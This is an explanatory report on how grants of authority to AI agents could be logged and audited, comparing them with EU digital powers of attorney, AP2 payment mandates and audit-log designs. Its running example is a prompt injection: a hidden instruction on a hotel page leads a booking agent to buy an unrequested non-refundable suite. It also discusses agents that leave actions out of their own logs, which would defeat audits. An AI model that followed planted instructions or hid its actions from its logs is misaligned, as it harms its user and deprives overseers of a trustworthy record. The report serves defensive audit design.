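Company registers in different EU countries are connected, but a power of attorney from one country often needs translation and certification before an authority in another will accept it. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2025) found that systems for digital powers of attorney in the Nordic and Baltic countries were at different stages of development and generally didn't work across borders.

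Directive (EU) 2025/25 creates a digital EU power of attorney for company procedures such as opening a branch or merging with a company in another member state. If a Spanish company wants to open a branch in Germany, it could use the form to authorise a German lawyer. The steps would be:

1. The company fills in a standard template with the lawyer's name, the scope and the type of representation.
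2. A court, notary or other authority checks the identity of the person granting the power and whether that person may act for the company.
3. The company gives the lawyer the electronically authenticated document.
4. The German register must accept it as evidence that the lawyer may represent the company.

The same checks apply when the company amends or revokes the power. They stop an impostor from cancelling it, but may delay a company that urgently needs to dismiss the lawyer.

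The directive doesn't create a public log of these powers. It lets each state decide whether companies must file them, and their revocations, in a register. Alfaro Águila-Real, in *The European Digital Power of Attorney*, stresses that the new document is neither a general business power nor a public database of representatives. Someone must still check that the power covers the transaction and that the company hasn't revoked it.

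Alfaro Águila-Real, a professor of commercial law, doubts that many companies will use the digital EU power of attorney. He expects most small companies never to need one, and companies that occasionally expand abroad to need one once or twice in several decades. Large groups may use it more often, but they already have lawyers who handle the paperwork. The European Commission estimated that the wider proposal could save companies about €437 million a year. Alfaro Águila-Real objects that the estimate doesn't show how many companies will use the power or what the whole system will cost.

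The directive gave the Commission until 31 July 2026 to adopt the template. Member states have until 31 July 2027 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 31 July 2028.

The European Business Wallet would cover more of a company's everyday dealings with authorities. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 so that companies could prove their identity, exchange official documents and manage their representatives' authority digitally, according to a note by the Council of the EU. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position in June 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* reports that the Council does not want the wallet's authorisation system to affect existing powers of attorney under national or EU law.

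MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reported on 10 September that lawmakers had approved a draft of the plan, which still had to go before the full Parliament. EU leaders want a final agreement by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*.

If the wallet becomes law, it could give companies a standard way to show which employee or adviser may act for them. The Council's changes also cover exchanging authorisation data with national registers, which might eventually let a service check a wallet against a public entry. This could show whether the manager who authorised an AI purchasing agent had the authority to do so.

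### Where the comparison breaks down

Legal registers are updated far more slowly than agents act. From July 2028, the EU directive will give companies up to 15 working days to file a change, and registers up to 10 more to enter it once the formalities are complete. A change could therefore take five weeks to appear, or longer if the formalities take time. An intruder who charged Ana's employer €2,000 a day could take €70,000 in that time. A 15-day grace period would also be unsuitable for agents, since a bank's software can check a log before each payment.

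The careful checks before registration don't scale either. A million agents would need an estimated 100,000 grant entries a day. If a notary and a court clerk together spent ten minutes on each entry, the work would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. An agent log would have to rely on automatic checks of signatures and scopes, which can't detect that someone tricked Ana into approving a grant.

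The legal rules also depend on what people know. K loses the protection of section 15 if K knew that V had dismissed P. What counts as knowledge is less clear when a bank's software approves a payment. The software may have downloaded Ana's revocation but not processed it, or an employee may have read her e-mail while the payment system still held the old grant. A rule based on when the revocation entered the log would avoid much of this argument, but it would have to cover times when the log was unavailable.

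More basically, the law treats P as a person and an AI agent as software. Only natural persons can hold Prokura, as Universität Siegen's *Die Prokura, §§ 48 HGB* notes, so V could not register an agent in P's place. If P signs without authority and V isn't bound, K can generally claim against P. P also risks dismissal, and prosecution for serious abuse. These risks discourage many people from misusing their authority. An AI agent has no assets that K could claim, and it can't be imprisoned.

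A grant log would therefore need to name both the agent and a person or company responsible for it. For Ana's card grant, the entry could name the travel company that operates the agent. Lawmakers or courts would still have to decide when the company pays for its agent's mistakes and when Ana does. If the agent had passed the work to another company's agent, the company at fault might not be in the log.

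## Can a public record of grants be joined to private records of actions?

V's entry in the commercial register is public, but V and K each keep a private copy of their juice contract in case they disagree. Records for AI agents could be divided similarly, with grants in a public log and actions in private files that people open only when something goes wrong.

### From "manage my travel" to a single ticket

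Grants range from broad to almost as specific as the actions they authorize. A grant to "manage my travel" leaves almost every decision to the agent. Nelson points out that a receipt for "manage my calendar" is still valid after the agent has sent 400 emails. A grant to "buy this ticket for €312 today" is so specific that a record of the action would add only whether the purchase went through.

Suppose Ana takes six trips a year. For each one, her agent makes 200 tool calls, mostly searches, and four payments for a flight, a hotel and two train tickets. The table shows what happens as she narrows her grants.

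| What Ana approves | Entries a year | What an entry reveals | Most that one malicious web page could cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manage my travel", for a year | 1 | That she uses this travel company | €5,000, her card's limit |
| Each trip, up to €600 | 6 | When she travels, and her budget | €600 |
| For each trip, transport up to €350 and a hotel up to €250 | 12 | Also the destination | €350 |
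| Each payment | 24 | The airline or hotel, the date and the price | Nothing, unless she approves it |
| An action log, for comparison | 1,200 | Every search and payment | Depends on the grant |

The narrowest grants produce only 2% as many entries as the action log, but they reveal much more than 2% of its information because they disclose the payments, which are the most informative of the 1,200 actions. Privacy and Ana's patience therefore limit how narrow public grants can be long before storage does.

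### One-off approvals for risky actions

Ana can combine a broad grant for routine bookings with separate approvals for risky ones. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from their company, ChainIT. The agent acts alone within set purposes, payees and amounts. If a transaction involves a new payee, a larger amount or an irreversible payment method, a person must approve that exact transaction with a biometric check.

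Nelson's one-off receipts serve the same purpose. Each contains the hash of the original receipt, so a reader can see which grant it extends.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) applies the idea inside organisations. In the draft's example, an agent wants to transfer $2.4 million, and two named people must approve within fifteen minutes. Each signs a hash that covers the amount, the account and the policy, so nobody can reuse the signatures for a different transfer. Approvers also sign refusals.

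A signature can't prove that the approver saw the right details. Schrock considers this the most serious risk, because software could show one transfer and get a signature for another. To limit approval fatigue, the draft reserves signatures for rare, high-risk actions and recommends watching for approvals that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the request.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), gives Ana two ways to authorize a purchase. She can approve a finished basket herself by signing a *closed mandate* for that exact purchase. If she won't be available, she can sign an *open mandate* in advance, with constraints such as a budget. The agent later signs the closed mandate and attaches the open one, and the seller and the payment companies check that the purchase meets her constraints.

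Each purchase has two closed mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the basket, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The payment mandate refers to the basket by a hash, so the bank can check the link without seeing what Ana bought. The hash also covers the seller's signature, which AP2 requires to include some randomness so that nobody can identify the basket by hashing likely ones until one matches.

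AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. This safeguard depends on the agent's honesty, even though AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A seller can't see what the agent has bought from other sellers, so the bank would have to count how often the mandate is used.

### Linking private actions to a public grant

These approvals don't have to be public. Mandates pass only between the parties to a purchase, and a travel company could keep its action log to itself while tying it to the public log in two ways:

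```
PUBLIC LOG                            TRAVEL COMPANY'S PRIVATE LOG

grant 4f9a61c07be25d13       <-----   10:02  charge 580.00 EUR,
  charge card 1, up to 600 EUR               under grant 4f9a61c07be25d13

root hash, 10:00 to 11:00    <-----   all entries from 10:00 to 11:00
```

The first way to join the two records is for each private action entry to cite the public grant behind it. In Nelson's protocol, each entry contains the hash of the receipt that authorised the action, along with the action's type, its destination, a hash of its contents, a timestamp and the agent's signature. An auditor who obtains an entry can look up the grant and check that the action was within the grant's scope and took place before the grant ended. Thousands of private entries can cite the same public grant, and someone who sees only the grant can't tell how often the agent used it.

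The second link makes later edits detectable. If the company changed the €580 charge in January, its entries would no longer produce the root hash it had published on 7 December. Nelson recommends publishing such roots because a private hash chain doesn't reveal whether someone has cut off its end or kept two versions. The company could still alter an entry before it published that hour's root, but publishing roots more often would shorten that period.

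### Linking a request to its outcome

An audit architecture first posted in May 2026 would connect more kinds of record. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, someone has to compare records from all three companies. The draft proposes four types:

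- *Interaction records* contain the user's requests, the model's replies, and any approvals or refusals.
- *Delegation records* show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- *Authorisation transition records* show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new grant, a narrower scope or a revocation.
- *Action records* describe what the agent did, at the point where it took effect.

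The user's side produces the interaction records, and the agent produces the action and delegation records. Each service keeps its own record of the request it received. All these records contain the same trace identifier and a reference to the preceding event, so an auditor can work back from the ticket to the request.

Delegation and authorisation records are close to what a grant log would hold, and a system could publish those while keeping the other two types private. The draft also allows the public log to hold only a hash of a record. But Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time. A root hash published every hour, whether or not any agent was active, would reveal less. The trace identifier is another risk, because services that shared their records could use it to follow a user from one service to the next. The draft suggests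 encrypting it for the auditor or giving each service a different one.

The architecture is still at an early stage, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the two authors posted a revised draft in September.

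### Recording decisions instead of effects

Another option is to record what a system allowed an agent to do, without recording what happened next. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that allows, denies or postpones each action an agent proposes. Each record contains a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision, the time and the previous record's hash. An auditor who has the action, the policy and the state can rerun the decision and should get the same result.

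For Ana's hotel, this record would show that the checkpoint allowed the €580 charge, but not whether the bank paid it. It would also show attempts that the checkpoint blocked, which a log of effects leaves out. Nelson considers refusals the best evidence for reconstructing an incident, because an agent influenced by hidden instructions tends to try things at the edge of its scope. The hotel owner's trick would not have caused a refusal, since the booking was within the grant.

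A decision log needs an entry for every proposed action, so it would be about as long as an action log.

### A disputed hotel charge

Suppose Ana notices the €580 charge in January and disputes it. She had asked for a refundable room near the conference, and the agent booked a non-refundable suite. If the companies had used AP2 mandates, a public grant log and a private action log with published roots, the evidence would be spread out like this:

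| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The card grant | The public log, with copies held by Ana and the bank | The agent could spend up to €600 on airlines and hotels |
| Ana's request | Ana's phone and the travel company | She wanted a refundable room |
| The checkout mandate and receipt | The hotel and the travel company | The agent bought a non-refundable suite |
| The payment mandate and receipt | The bank, the card network, the payment processor and the travel company | The payment was for that basket |
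| The agent's action log | The travel company, with root hashes in the public log | The agent read the hotel's page before booking |
| A copy of the hotel's page | The travel company, if it saved one | The hidden instruction |

The investigation could then go as follows:

1. The bank looks up the grant and finds that the charge was within its limits on 7 December.
2. The bank asks the hotel or the travel company for the checkout mandate. It hashes the basket and compares the result with the hash in the payment mandate. They match, so the payment was for the suite.
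3. Ana supplies her original request, which shows that the agent bought something she hadn't asked for.
4. The travel company opens its log entries for that morning and proves that they match the published root. One entry contains a hash of the hotel's page. The saved copy has the same hash, and it contains the hidden instruction.

The first two steps help the bank, because they show that it paid within the grant. Ana's case against the hotel or the travel company depends on the last two steps. The travel company holds most of the evidence for those, and may have to refund her if it hands that evidence over. AP2's specification doesn't include rules for keeping and retrieving records, so a contract or a law would have to require the company to keep its records until January.

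### An honest-looking log with a missing entry

Published roots and signatures protect the entries in a log, but they don't show that the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make the claim testable, the firm narrows it to emails with attachments in March, and requires a grant that covers the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery. The records are invented, but they show how a check can go wrong:

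- For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user clicked in the chat window. The server has no matching grant. If the server's record is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For another email, the server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its data. The missing part might have included a grant, so the auditor can't decide either way.
- The agent's log contains three emails and passes every signature and hash check. The gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

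Zhao proves that examining the agent's log alone cannot rule out such an omission. An agent that sent three emails and an agent that sent four but recorded three can produce identical logs, so any test of the log gives the same result for both. According to Zhao, an experiment in *Hearsay* supports this. A hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

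Checking that a log is complete therefore requires a second record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point every relevant action must pass through. For Ana's payments, this can be the bank's list of charges. If the bank shows a charge that isn't in the travel company's log, the company has left something out. Her calendar provider can check calendar lookups in the same way. The web pages the agent read mattered most in the hotel case, but there is no obvious party with a complete list of them.

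A public grant log would strengthen such checks. An auditor needs a complete record of grants to show that an action had none, and the firm in Zhao's example lost part of its record. Monitors would hold copies of a public log, so a failed data transfer at one company couldn't erase it. If the rules required a logged grant for every payment, a payment without one would prove a violation.

### Receipts from the services

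The services that an agent uses could also write the second record for Ana. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service signs a receipt for every request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Each receipt includes a hash of the agent's token, and the owner searches for that hash to find the receipts. Creating a receipt takes the service about half a millisecond. The travel company can't forge these receipts, and it can't remove them from the log without detection.

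But the result is a public action log with encrypted contents. At 467 bytes per receipt, 50 million daily actions would add 23 GB a day. Strangers could still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belonged to the same token. Ana would also have to keep every token to search for its receipts, and an agent with one-hour credentials would have used about 1,180 tokens under her card grant. If the receipts cited the grant instead, she could find them all with one search, but so could anyone else who knew the grant's identifier.

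Even a search with the right token may miss some receipts, because, as Figuera acknowledges, a log operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. Ana could download the whole log or search several independent copies, but either would take more work. If she lost her private key, she could no longer read any of her receipts. More fundamentally, services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026.

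Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Publishing a root hash doesn't force a company to open its log either. If the company sent Ana a signed daily count of the entries under her grant, she could prove that an entry was missing, but not what it contained.

Zhao argues that an auditor who finds a gap should report it as a gap, not a violation, but doesn't say who should bear the uncertainty. A contract could settle that, for example by making the travel company refund any charge for which it can't produce the records. Losing the records would then cost the company as much as losing the dispute.
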